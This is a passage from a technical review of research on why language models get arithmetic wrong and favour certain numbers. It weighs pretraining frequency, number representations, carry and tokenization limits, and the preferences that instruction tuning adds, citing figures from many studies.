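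With four examples, the gap would have been about 33 points if all of the remaining errors had involved the rarest tenth of terms, so high accuracy alone does not explain why the actual gap was so small. Razeghi and colleagues suggest that the task is easy because the model only has to put a 0 at the end of the number in the question. It can do that without knowing how large the number is, so an imprecise representation of the value would do little harm. Converting years to months requires multiplying by 12, and the gap on that task was still 58.7 points with 16 examples. The researchers also say they may have missed an effect of frequency in the decades task because they counted the wrong thing.

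#### What the gap leaves open

Razeghi and colleagues measured how often the models were right, not which wrong answers they gave, so the accuracy gap fits two views. Models may learn rare numbers less well, or they may default to common answers, which would favour common operands because their products are often common too. The researchers make no causal claim, and small or round numbers are both more common and easier to multiply.

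Even the rarer numbers in the study occurred millions of times in the Pile. A model could probably learn the value of 23 from that many examples, but it may have seen far fewer examples of 23 in a multiplication, and fewer still of 23 × 18 = 414. In multiplication, the accuracy gap between common and rare terms was largest when the researchers ranked terms by how often the operand and the answer appeared together. The model may therefore have learned the number but not the multiplication fact.

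### How many examples a fact needs

Research on facts other than sums gives some idea of how many examples a model needs. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, examined 24 relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city. They asked whether a simple formula could replace the network's own computation for a whole relation:

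o ≈ Ws + b

In this formula, s is the running state at the subject (say, "France") in a middle layer, and o is the final state from which the model predicts the object ("Paris"). The researchers calculated W and b from eight examples of the relation. They used the formula to edit one subject's state so that the model would give another subject's answer. For example, an edit might make the model complete a sentence about the trumpeter Miles Davis with "guitar". The relation's causality score is the share of edits that worked.

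These scores rose with the number of times subjects and objects appeared together in the corpus, with a correlation of 0.82. They correlated less strongly with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Scores were above 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. The researchers could follow the OLMo models through training, and they found that how early a model reached that count made no difference.

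However, a model can answer correctly without a simple representation. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, and the relation's causality score was 44%. The larger OLMo still named the right constellation 84% of the time when given five examples in the prompt.

Merullo and colleagues did not test arithmetic, so their thresholds may not apply to it. If they do, a two-digit number that occurs millions of times is far above them, but a particular combination of two operands and their product could easily fall below them. Both studies found stronger associations for some co-occurrence counts than for single terms. Neither shows that co-occurrence improves a model's answers. To show that, researchers would have to remove the relevant documents and retrain the model.

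### Numbers on a compressed line

Frequency might also affect how precisely a model distinguishes one number from the next. Researchers can look for this by recording the running state for many numbers and using principal component analysis (PCA) to project the states onto the line along which they vary most. Many studies find a compressed line, on which large numbers lie closer together than small ones. If the model spaced numbers evenly, 902 and 903 would be as far apart as 2 and 3.

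*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) derives a theoretical reason to expect this, using an idealised model. The model places every number on a line of fixed length, and a constant amount of noise blurs each position. Let p(n) be the frequency of the number n and g(n) the space the line gives it. If the reward for telling n apart from its neighbours is proportional to p(n), the best arrangement maximises the sum of p(n) × ln g(n), subject to the spaces adding up to 1. This is mathematically the same problem as choosing next-token probabilities in the toy corpus, where the best predictions matched the frequencies, so each number should get space in proportion to its frequency.

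If frequency falls as 1/n, the best line is approximately logarithmic. On a line from 1 to 1,000, the numbers up to 10 would take up 39% of the length, those from 11 to 100 30%, and those from 101 to 1,000 31%. If frequency fell as 1/n², the numbers up to 10 would take up 94%. A steeper decline in frequency in the corpus should therefore produce a more compressed line.

#### Comparing corpora

Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues, in *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, tested this prediction on four corpora and nine base models trained on them. They counted the whole numbers from 0 to 10,000 in each corpus and fitted the formula

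count(N) ∝ N^α

The exponent α determines how steeply frequency declines. Frequency falls as 1/n when α is −1 and as 1/n² when α is −2, as it does for number words in books.

A second fitted quantity, β, describes each model's number line, and a smaller β means more compression. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, an earlier study with an author in common, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) explain how such a factor works by comparing the positions of numbers around successive powers of ten. If the distance from 100 to 1,000 is ten times the distance from 10 to 100, as on an ordinary ruler, β is 10. If the distances are equal, β is 1 and the line is logarithmic. If the distances shrink, β is below 1.

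Awad and colleagues found that models trained on corpora with a flatter decline had larger values of β, as the theory predicts. Models with less compressed lines were also better at judging which of two numbers was larger. The researchers describe this evidence as correlational. The four corpora provide only four values of α, and they could differ in other relevant ways. For example, a corpus with more large numbers may also contain more mathematics.

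The measured compression also depends on the method. For Mistral 7B, AlQuabeh and colleagues obtained a β of 1.05 with PCA and 14.87 with a method based on the direction that best tracks the numbers' actual values. They also tested strings of random letters with as many tokens as the numbers. For a Pythia model, β was 0.53 for the letters and 0.54 for the numbers, so some of the apparent compression of numbers may come from string length.

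#### Frequency or size?

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, examined 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in instruction-tuned Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The distances between the numbers' representations followed a logarithmic scale in all three models. In the Llama layers where the pattern was clearest, logarithmic spacing explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distance, compared with 14% to 32% for even spacing. A base version of Llama had the same pattern, which suggests that the pattern comes from pretraining. In 500,000 web documents, which were not the models' training data, the frequency of a whole number n fell as 1/n^0.77.

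When Cacioli repeated the analysis with 26 nouns of similar frequency, their arrangement reflected meaning much more than frequency, so frequency alone does not place tokens on a line. The logarithmic spacing could also come from how people use numbers, since a difference of one matters more between 2 and 3 than between 902 and 903.

Comparing numbers that are close in size but differ greatly in frequency could separate the effects of the two. In the British National Corpus, 100 is about 17 times as common as 99, so the theory predicts that it should get about 17 times as much space on the line. A smooth curve fitted to numbers from small to large cannot show such a difference.

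A well-organised number line also does not guarantee correct comparisons. The Mistral model that Cacioli tested had a logarithmic line but scored 50% when asked which of two numerals was larger, because it chose according to the order of the options. Llama scored 99.9% on the same task. In a less exact task that compared phrases such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", Cacioli shifted Llama's running state along the direction that encodes size. Applying the shift in an early layer changed the model's choices slightly, but applying it in the later layer where the logarithmic pattern was strongest had almost no effect.

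### Are rare numbers noisier?

In *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (April 2026), Cacioli found that the representations of more frequent numbers vary more from one sentence to another. We might expect the reverse if rare numbers have noisy representations. This follow-up study used the same 26 numbers, each in the same five sentences, and measured how far a number's five running states lay from their average. The rank correlation between frequency and variability was about 0.84 in all three models tested, though variability fell by only 10% to 15% between the smallest and largest numbers.

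Cacioli attributes the extra variation in how models represent common numbers to the range of contexts in which those numbers appear. A 2 may belong to a date, a score, a price or a recipe, so the model learns to represent it differently in each. A number such as 700 has fewer uses. On this account, the extra variation contains information about the sentence and is not a sign of poor learning.

The finding weakens the case that rare numbers have unstable representations, but it does not show whether those representations are accurate. If training had placed 863 too close to 864, the mistake could be identical in all five sentences, with zero variability. The study also covers just 26 numbers, and the common ones are mostly small.

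### From a poor representation to a wrong answer

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, checked whether models handle frequent numbers better and found no clear or consistent advantage. They tested 13 text embedding models, which turn a sentence into one list of values so that search software can compare sentences. Each test gave the model a question, such as who owns over 15% of a company, and two answers that differed only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. The model passed if its representation of the question was closer to that of the correct answer than to that of the wrong one.

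Deng and colleagues inferred how frequent each number was from the size of its token's embedding, rather than by counting it in a corpus, because earlier research had found that common tokens tend to have smaller embeddings. They then compared the numbers in the smaller half of embedding sizes with those in the larger half. This is a rough measure of frequency, and errors in it would hide a real difference. The models also averaged only 54% on a test where guessing gives 50%, which left little room for better performance on frequent numbers. The result counts against a large, general benefit from frequency in this kind of model, but it provides little evidence about arithmetic in models that generate text.

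Researchers have also drawn different conclusions from the embeddings inside text-generating models. Zhou, Fu and colleagues, in *FoNE*, state that the embeddings of number tokens mainly reflect how common the numbers are, not their numerical properties. But Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, recovered the values of number tokens from their embeddings with almost perfect accuracy in most of the models they tested. These were Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models, which all use multi-digit tokens. The researchers trained a small decoder, called a probe, on some of the number tokens and tested it on others. The probe used wave-like patterns in the embeddings that repeat at regular intervals along the number sequence. Both findings can be true, because an embedding contains thousands of values and can encode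 both a token's frequency and its exact number.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* that these wave-like patterns are almost interchangeable between model families. So even the rarer tokens for numbers up to 999 usually have accurate embeddings. The finding does not extend to longer numbers, which these models split into several tokens.

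Kadlčík and colleagues also tested whether the few inaccurate embeddings cause errors. Depending on the model and task, between 0% and 41% of wrong additions and subtractions involved an operand that the probe had decoded incorrectly. The share tended to be higher where the probe decoded more numbers incorrectly, which would also happen by chance. The probe worked poorly on the largest OLMo 2 model, yet that model got only 0.05% of additions wrong, so a model may still be able to use an embedding that the probe cannot decode.

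Their repair experiment gives more direct evidence. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3, the probe misread only four numbers (0, 4, 977 and 999), and the researchers adjusted those four embeddings to fit the pattern of the rest. Errors fell from 17.6% to 13.0% in additions involving these numbers, and from 8.5% to 7.7% in multiplications. Inaccurate embeddings can therefore cause wrong answers, at least on this small scale. Rarity might explain the poor embeddings of 977 and 999, but 0 and 4 are among the most common numbers in text.

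## The view that errors come from how the model calculates and how numbers are split

A third view is that errors come from the calculation itself. Models learn procedures for arithmetic, but these are incomplete and fail at particular points, such as a carry or the boundary between two tokens. On this view, models make more errors with rare numbers mainly because those numbers tend to be long, and long numbers need more steps.

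If this view is right, two sums with the same pattern of carries should be equally hard, however common their numbers are. Splitting the same numbers into different tokens should change the errors. A particular fault in the procedure should also explain the wrong answers, whether or not the wrong digits are common.

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, observed that models' wrong answers are often close to the right ones digit by digit but not in value. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which equals 833, a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. On 5,000 sums of seven numbers, most of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. The model gets about half of all sums of seven two-digit numbers right. There are around 10¹⁴ such sums, far more than any corpus could contain, so it cannot have memorised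 them, though it could still have learned the parts of a sum from frequent examples.

### Which documents teach a model to calculate

If models learn procedures, the training documents that matter most for a calculation should be those that show the method, even if they don't contain the answer. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters.

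The direct way to measure a document's effect is to remove it from the corpus, retrain the model and compare the answers. That is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. An influence function estimates the effect by calculating how the trained weights would shift if one document, x, counted slightly more in training:

influence of x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, L(x, θ) for its loss on the document and f(θ) for the log-probability of the answer. The calculation runs from right to left:

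1. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss on the document rises fastest. The minus sign reverses it, because training lowers the loss.
2. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the loss on the whole corpus curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the shift in directions where the other documents strongly constrain the weights.
3. Multiplying by ∇f converts the shift in the weights into a change in the answer's log-probability.

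A score of 1 means the document raises the log-probability by 1, which makes the answer about 2.7 times as probable. The Hessian of a model with billions of weights is too large to compute, so Ruis and colleagues approximated it. They also considered only the feed-forward layers.

The researchers scored how much 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, influenced each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, or a linear equation. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer for 55% of factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and 0%. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found answers to individual steps in documents outside the top 500, so the answers were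 not simply missing from the sample.

Documents that helped with one reasoning question also tended to help with others that needed the same method but used different numbers. This was mostly not true of factual questions, or of control questions that resembled the reasoning ones but required no reasoning. The 100 most influential documents included code or a formula for calculating a slope for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one.

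The study is good evidence that models learn methods, but weaker evidence about errors. Ruis and colleagues chose types of calculation that the models got right at least 80% of the time. Their method also ranks individual documents, so it could miss a preference for the digit 1, which would come from millions of documents that each have a tiny effect. Their sample covered only part of the corpus, so it may also have missed rare but influential documents. The researchers say explicitly that they do not claim reasoning is independent of pretraining statistics.

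### Adding 147 and 255

Llama 3 8B reads "147 + 255 =" as four tokens and produces 402 as one. Together, several studies of the model's internal workings give a rough account of how it computes the sum.

#### Digits on circles

Levy and Geva found that the model represents each digit of a number as a point on a circle. The digit d has the coordinates

(cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10))

so each step from one digit to the next is a turn of 36 degrees. For 147, the hundreds digit is at 36 degrees on its circle, the tens digit at 144 and the units digit at 252. The digits 9 and 0 are neighbours.

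The researchers trained probes to read these positions from the running state. For numbers up to 2,000, the probes recovered every digit correctly 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, even though Mistral uses single-digit tokens. A probe for the number as a whole succeeded less than 1% of the time.

To test whether the model uses the circles, Levy and Geva gave it questions such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which changes the digit by 5. Moving the tens digit, for example, should change the answer to 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer in 10% to 15% of cases, compared with 0.1% expected by chance, and came close in about half. The circles therefore affect the answer, but the model probably also represents numbers in other ways.

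The wave-like patterns in number embeddings are closely related to these circles. A pair of waves that repeats every ten numbers puts 7, 17 and 147 at the same point on a circle, which identifies the units digit. Štefánik and colleagues found that the 63 strongest wave frequencies were the same in all eight models they compared, and that the pattern continues through the layers. Kadlčík and colleagues found that the embeddings of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 deviate from this pattern.

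Štefánik and colleagues also took questions that models had answered wrongly and shifted the running state towards the wave pattern of the right answer. With the best settings, this corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. Since the method requires knowing the right answer, it mainly confirms that the model uses these wave patterns to produce its output.

#### A collection of partial rules

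Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced the next steps in Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J. A few parts of the attention layers copy information about the two numbers and the operation to the position of the equals sign. Feed-forward neurons in the middle and later layers then produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, are enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on each operation.

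Each of these neurons follows a simple rule. For example, one neuron in Llama 3 8B activates when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range, so it helps with 226 − 68 = 158. Other neurons respond to the size of one operand or to whether it is even. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to such a rule. They call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

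For 147 + 255, one rule might favour answers from 380 to 420 and another might favour answers ending in 2. Only 382, 392, 402 and 412 satisfy both, so the model needs further rules to select 402. If those rules are weak, it may answer 392 or 412. Both are off by 10, which fits Levy and Geva's finding that most errors are multiples of 10 or 100.

To test whether the rules cause correct answers, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell by 29 points on average, from about 95%, on questions to which the rule applied, and fell less on other questions. They also compared 50 questions that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The relevant neurons raised the score of the correct answer slightly less on the questions it got wrong, though there were no fewer of them. All of these models produced answers as multi-digit tokens, and the researchers note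 that models with single-digit tokens may calculate differently.

#### Carries

A model with single-digit tokens has to write the 4 in 402 before the 0 or the 2. The hundreds digits add up to only 3 (1 + 2), so the correct first digit depends on whether there is a carry from the tens. The tens digits add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if the units do, which happens here because 7 + 5 = 12.

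*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) argues that models check only the next column for a carry. This works for 147 + 293, where the tens add up to 13 and produce a carry whatever the ones are. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so the carry depends on the ones, and a model limited to this rule would have to guess whether the hundreds digit is 3 or 4.

The researchers tested Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on five sets of 100 sums with different carry patterns. Both models did well when one column was enough to determine the carry. They struggled with the first digit of the answer when the tens added up to 9, whether there was a carry from the units (246 + 155 = 401) or not (256 + 142 = 398). Llama 3 8B, which splits numbers into three-digit tokens, had the same problem with carries between tokens. Its accuracy on the last digit of the answer's first token fell sharply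 in sums like 111,382 + 111,634, where that digit depends on a carry that starts two columns to its right.

Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the 94.6% to 98.0% they measured. But they treat all 19 possible column sums, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. With random digits, 9 is the most common sum and occurs 10% of the time, so the rule should be right only 95% of the time. Three of the four measured figures are above 97%, which suggests that the models sometimes use the units as well.

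More capable models also have trouble with carries. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading models of 2025 on long additions and attributes most of their errors to two faults: misaligning the two numbers, and mishandling a carry when a column adds up to 9 or 10. Together these account for 87.9% of errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% by GPT-5 and 92.4% by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The carry errors mostly behaved as if they were independent of one another. If a model mishandles each such carry with probability p, it handles all n of them correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 2% risk each time, ten such carries reduce accuracy to 82%.

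*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested small base models on 16,991 multiplications. In the small Qwen models, wrong digits towards the right-hand end of the answer usually had the correct parity (odd or even), while errors further left tended to be carries that were off by one. A preference for common digits would not by itself preserve parity.

### Comparing 110 cm and 1.2 m

Partial rules can also explain errors in comparisons. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models which of two lengths or weights was larger. To compare 110 cm with 1.2 m, a person would convert both to the same unit. On a logarithmic scale, the correct answer depends on adding two differences:

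log₁₀(110/1.2) + log₁₀(0.01/1) ≈ 1.96 − 2 = −0.04

The first term compares the numbers and the second compares the units. The result is negative, so 1.2 m is larger.

The models were accurate when the total was far from zero and much less accurate when it was close. For comparisons with a total within 0.2 of zero, the correct total explained only 2% of the variation in how strongly a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model preferred one answer. Two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76%. Changing the model's internal representation of these cues also changed its answers more reliably than changing its representations of the converted lengths. The study's linear methods could miss more complicated rules, but they predict many of the errors without any information about how common the numbers are.

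### Splitting numbers from the left or the right

Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, changed how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split numbers without changing the numbers. Both models group digits in threes from the left, but adding commas forces them to group from the right, as people do.

| | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 208 0 | 8 302 080 |
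| Second number | 352 945 6 | 3 529 456 |
| Sum | 118 315 36 | 11 831 536 |

When the digits are grouped from the left, the tokens of the answer no longer line up with those of the two numbers. Across 90 additions, grouping from the right raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8%, and that of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 from 84.4% to 98.9%. The commas used to group the digits are common in written numbers, so familiarity could have explained the gain, but spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs gave similar results. Adding extra tokens without changing the grouping did not help.

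When the answer had more digits than either number, GPT-3.5 was right only 8.25% of the time with the usual grouping of digits. Nearly all the wrong answers had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. Most of the remaining errors were off by one in the last digit of a token. That digit depends on a carry from a token the model has not yet produced, so these errors resemble those Baeumel and colleagues found.

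Singh and Strouse also checked whether GPT-3.5 was replacing correct tokens with more common ones. They did not have its training corpus, so they estimated frequency from the order in which the tokenizer created its tokens, which roughly follows how common they were. The wrong token was the more common one in 56% of 425 errors with the usual grouping and 60% of 25 errors with the other grouping. Only the first result differed significantly from the 50% expected by chance.

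The small effect appeared where the model was closest to guessing. In the fourth-digit errors, its probabilities were spread over about ten tokens, and it chose the most common one roughly 16% of the time instead of 10%. In the off-by-one errors, its probability was split mainly between two answers, and frequency made no difference. Tokenization explains where GPT-3.5 made errors, but a weak preference for common tokens may have influenced which wrong answers it gave.

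### Why models miscount letters

Counting letters allows a direct test of the effect of word frequency, because the letters in a rare word can be as easy to count as those in a common one. Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, gave eight models 10,000 words and asked how often each letter occurred. GPT-4o, the most accurate, made a mistake on 17% of the words, and most of the others made mistakes on more than half.

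Word frequency did not predict the errors. Its rank correlation with them was between −0.05 and 0.02 for all eight models. Errors depended much more on repeated letters, and their correlation with the number of repeats (a word's length minus its number of different letters) was between 0.45 and 0.72. The word frequencies came from a public collection of a trillion words because the models' own training text was mostly unavailable.

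The result supports the view that the model's procedure causes the errors, but not the view that tokenization does. Models were about equally likely to miscount a letter that appeared twice whether the two copies were in the same token or in different ones.

Fu, Ferrando and colleagues found that models had more trouble counting common letters than rare ones, which they attribute to common letters being repeated more often. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) also found that models counted rare letters more accurately, by 6% to 12%. Neither result fits the idea that models handle rare items worse.

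Word frequency has no effect in this letter-counting task, but the frequency of the answers could still matter. When a letter appeared two or three times, most wrong counts were too low. Fu, Ferrando and colleagues suggest that models may tend to answer 0 or 1 because they mostly saw those counts in training.

### Skewed digits without a skewed corpus

Faulty procedures could also produce too many 1s. Shao and colleagues compared models' answers with an even 10% share for each digit, but there is no reason to expect wrong answers to be evenly distributed, even in a model with no preference for any digit.

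When a model adds numbers, missing a carry makes a digit one too low, as in 302 instead of 402, and adding an unneeded carry makes it one too high, as in 498 instead of 398. In the middle of a number, these errors need not favour any digit, because some 2s become 1s while some 1s become 0s. At the front, they can make 1 more or less common, because a sum of two numbers that is longer than either of them always starts with 1, as in 702 + 455 = 1157. An unneeded carry there puts an extra 1 at the front of the wrong answer, and a missed carry removes the 1.

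**Off-by-one slips.** Suppose each digit is equally common and a slip moves it up or down by one at random, except that 0 can only become 1 and 9 can only become 8. Among the wrong digits, 1 and 8 will each make up 15%, 0 and 9 will each make up 5%, and the others will each make up 10%. Slips can therefore produce an excess of 1s without any influence from the training text. They cannot fully explain the results of Shao and colleagues, though, because they would produce an equal excess of 8s, which were scarce in Mistral 7B's answers. Even if every digit slipped, the share of 1s could not exceed 15%, and three of the four models in the earlier table exceeded that when evaluating functions. The excess also disappears if 0 can become 9 and 9 can become 0.

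A model may wrongly copy a digit from the question into its answer. Shao and colleagues balanced the digits in the correct answers, but the digits in the questions may still be unbalanced. If a quarter of the wrong digits are copies, and 1s make up 20% of the digits in the questions, then 12.5% of the wrong digits will be 1s even if the rest are evenly distributed.

Misreading a number can have a larger effect in multiplication. If two numbers are spread evenly between 10 and 100, about 24% of their products start with 1 and about 3% start with 9. If a model badly misreads one of the numbers but multiplies correctly, its wrong answer is also a product and has the same tendency to start with 1. A slight misreading would matter less, because the answer would stay close to the correct one.

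These mechanisms would produce different digit patterns at different positions. Random products often start with 1, for example, but only 4% of them end in 1. Running each faulty procedure on the benchmark's questions and counting the digits at each position would give a better baseline than 10%. The skew in Mistral's first wrong digits should be compared with that baseline too.

Llama 3.1's difficulty in repeating an 8 or 9 from the question is harder to explain this way. It is not obvious why a copying procedure would fail more often on an 8, so a procedural explanation would have to rest on some other difference between the questions.

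### Where the rules come from

All of these mechanisms are compatible with the view that number frequency causes errors. The model learned its partial rules from examples, and the training text contains many more examples of some calculations than of others. A rule for answers between 150 and 180 may be stronger than one for answers between 850 and 880 simply because the model saw more calculations with answers in that range.

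Existing evidence about how the rules develop is compatible with this. Nikankin and colleagues followed a Pythia model through training and found that its rules accumulated gradually. At each stage they examined, neurons that also followed the same rules at the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of the rules' contribution to performance. They did not compare each rule's strength with the number of relevant examples in the corpus.

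The carry rule could have a similar origin. Checking one column is enough for 90% of random sums of two numbers, so learning to check further helps a model little unless its training text contains many long carries. Baeumel and colleagues found that models adding eight or more numbers did even worse than the one-column rule predicts, and suspect that few such sums appeared in the models' training text.

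This reply changes which frequencies matter. A shortage of long carries in the corpus could cause errors on 147 + 255 even if 147, 255 and 402 were all common. Training statistics would then be a cause of the error, but not through a preference for common digits or a poor representation of rare numbers.

GPT-J calculates with partial rules and multiplies much more accurately when the first number is 24 than when it is 23. To test whether number frequency is connected to these rules, researchers could count the calculations involving each number in the model's training corpus, the Pile, and check whether the neurons that respond to 24 raise the correct answer's score more than those that respond to 23. If they do, frequency may affect accuracy through the rules. If the rules are equally strong for both numbers, the difference in accuracy must have another cause.

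## The view that number preferences are added after pretraining

Picking a random number requires no arithmetic, so calculation errors cannot explain why chat models keep returning 7, 42 or 73. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) made 75,600 requests for random numbers to six models in seven languages. The most common answers were 3 for the range 1 to 5, 7 for 1 to 10, and numbers such as 37, 42, 47 and 73 for 1 to 100. On the range 1 to 10, GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0 chose 7 about 80% of the time. Raising the temperature, which makes the probabilities of possible tokens more even, made little difference for several models.

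A model told not to pick its favourite number favours another one instead. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model returned 42 in 78% of 200 requests for a number from 1 to 100. When the prompt told it not to pick 42, it returned 37 in 52% of cases.

The usual explanation is that these numbers are common in the training text. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, conjecture that this is probably why models prefer 7 and 42. They also found a preference that frequency cannot explain. When they asked for a random choice from left, right, up, down and fire, the answer was most often "up". When they moved "up" and "down" to the front of the list, "left" and "right" became the most common answers, although the words' frequency in the training text had not changed.

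Coronado-Blázquez points out that a model choosing numbers by how often they appear in text would mostly answer 1, which the models almost never did. On this account, models reproduce the numbers that people give when they try to be random. In a survey of 200,000 people by the YouTube channel Veritasium, numbers containing a 7, such as 37 and 73, were popular, and multiples of 10 were the least popular. This explanation still relies on the training text, but on how often a number follows a request for a random one rather than how often it appears overall.

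If post-training creates these preferences, base models should lack them, even though they learned from the same pretraining text.

### Exact probabilities instead of samples

Most studies ask a model for a number many times and count the answers. With 100 requests for a number from 1 to 100, even a perfect random-number generator would miss about 37 of the numbers, so small preferences can't be distinguished from chance. The counts also depend on both the model's probabilities and the sampling software, which may discard unlikely tokens.

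In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Samar Ansari avoided both problems by calculating the probability of every possible answer. For each way of spelling a number n as tokens v₁, v₂ and so on, the calculation is

P(v₁) × P(v₂ | v₁) × … × P(stop | v₁, v₂, …)

The last factor is the probability that the model stops after the number. Without it, the probability of answering 1 would include answers of 17 from a model that writes 17 as two single-digit tokens. Many tokenizers also have different tokens for a number with and without a space before it, so Ansari added the results for both versions to get P(n).

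After rescaling these probabilities to add up to 1, Ansari measured how far they were from an even spread over the numbers 1 to N:

distance = ½ × Σ |P(n) − 1/N|

This total variation distance is the share of probability that would have to move to make every number equally likely. It is 0 for a perfectly even spread. For the range 1 to 30, a model that always answers 17 scores 0.967, because 29/30 of its probability would have to move to other numbers.

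As a check, Ansari drew 5,000 answers from one model. The most common number made up 58.7% of the valid answers, close to the calculated 57.9%.

### Fifteen models before and after tuning

Ansari compared 15 base models with their instruction-tuned versions, and all 15 chose numbers less uniformly after tuning. The table shows six of the pairs for the range 1 to 30.

| Model | Distance: base | Distance: tuned | Favourite: base | Favourite: tuned |
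|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.196 | 0.946 | 15 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

The base version of gemma-3-4b gave 17 a probability of 3.1%, slightly less than an even share, while the tuned version gave it 99.96%. Token sampling adds little to this concentration. A common setting that discards the least likely tokens increased the distance by a median of 0.035.

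Gu and colleagues found a similar change in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. When they asked for a digit from 0 to 9, the base model's probabilities for the ten digits ranged from 5.7% to 13.6%, while the version trained to reason gave the digit 3 a probability of 69.4%.

Tuning usually changes which number a model favours. The favourite stayed the same in only 3 of the 15 pairs, so tuning does not simply sharpen the base model's preference. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B favoured 17, with a probability of 17.8%. After tuning, the probability of 15 was 99.3% and the probability of 17 was close to zero. The probability of 17 rose in ten of the 15 pairs and fell in the other five.

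On short ranges, however, base models already lean towards familiar favourites such as 7. For the range 1 to 10, 7 was the most likely answer in 11 of Ansari's 16 sets of results for base models and 28 of the 33 for tuned models. Most of the tuned models received two versions of the prompt. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) found the same pattern in versions of Llama 3.1 asked for a number from 0 to 10. The base models slightly favoured 7, and the tuned versions favoured it much more strongly. Pretraining may therefore supply a weak preference for 7 that tuning strengthens.

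### Round numbers

A model that chose numbers by their frequency in text would often pick round ones. To test for this, Ansari divided the probability a model gave to a group of numbers by the probability the group would get if it were spread evenly across the numbers, so a ratio of 1 means no preference. The groups of multiples leave out both ends of the range. For the number 1, the ratio compares its probability with the average for the numbers between the two ends. The table gives the median ratio for each type of model.

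| Numbers | Models | 1 to 20 | 1 to 30 | 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 10 | Base | 0.99 | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| Multiples of 10 | Tuned | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Other multiples of 5 | Base | 1.31 | 1.33 | 1.10 |
| Other multiples of 5 | Tuned | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| The number 1 | Base | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| The number 1 | Tuned | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The results for 1 to 100 are the most informative because that range has nine multiples of 10 between its endpoints, while 1 to 30 has only two.

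Round numbers are frequent in text, yet tuned models almost never choose them, so the overall frequency of numbers in the pretraining corpus cannot explain these choices. It does not explain the base models' choices either. The base models gave multiples of 10 roughly the probability they would have if all numbers were equally likely, and gave 1, the most common number in English text, only about a third of the probability of a typical number.

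The drop after tuning may overstate how much models avoid round numbers. Once a model puts nearly all its probability on one or two numbers, most other small groups of numbers get almost none, so the median for nine arbitrary numbers could fall too. Ansari removed each model's favourite number before testing for a preference for odd numbers, but not before testing for round ones. A comparison with random groups of nine numbers would show how much of the drop comes from concentration alone. Even if concentration explains most of it, the numbers that tuned models favour are not the most frequent ones in text.

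### What tuning might add

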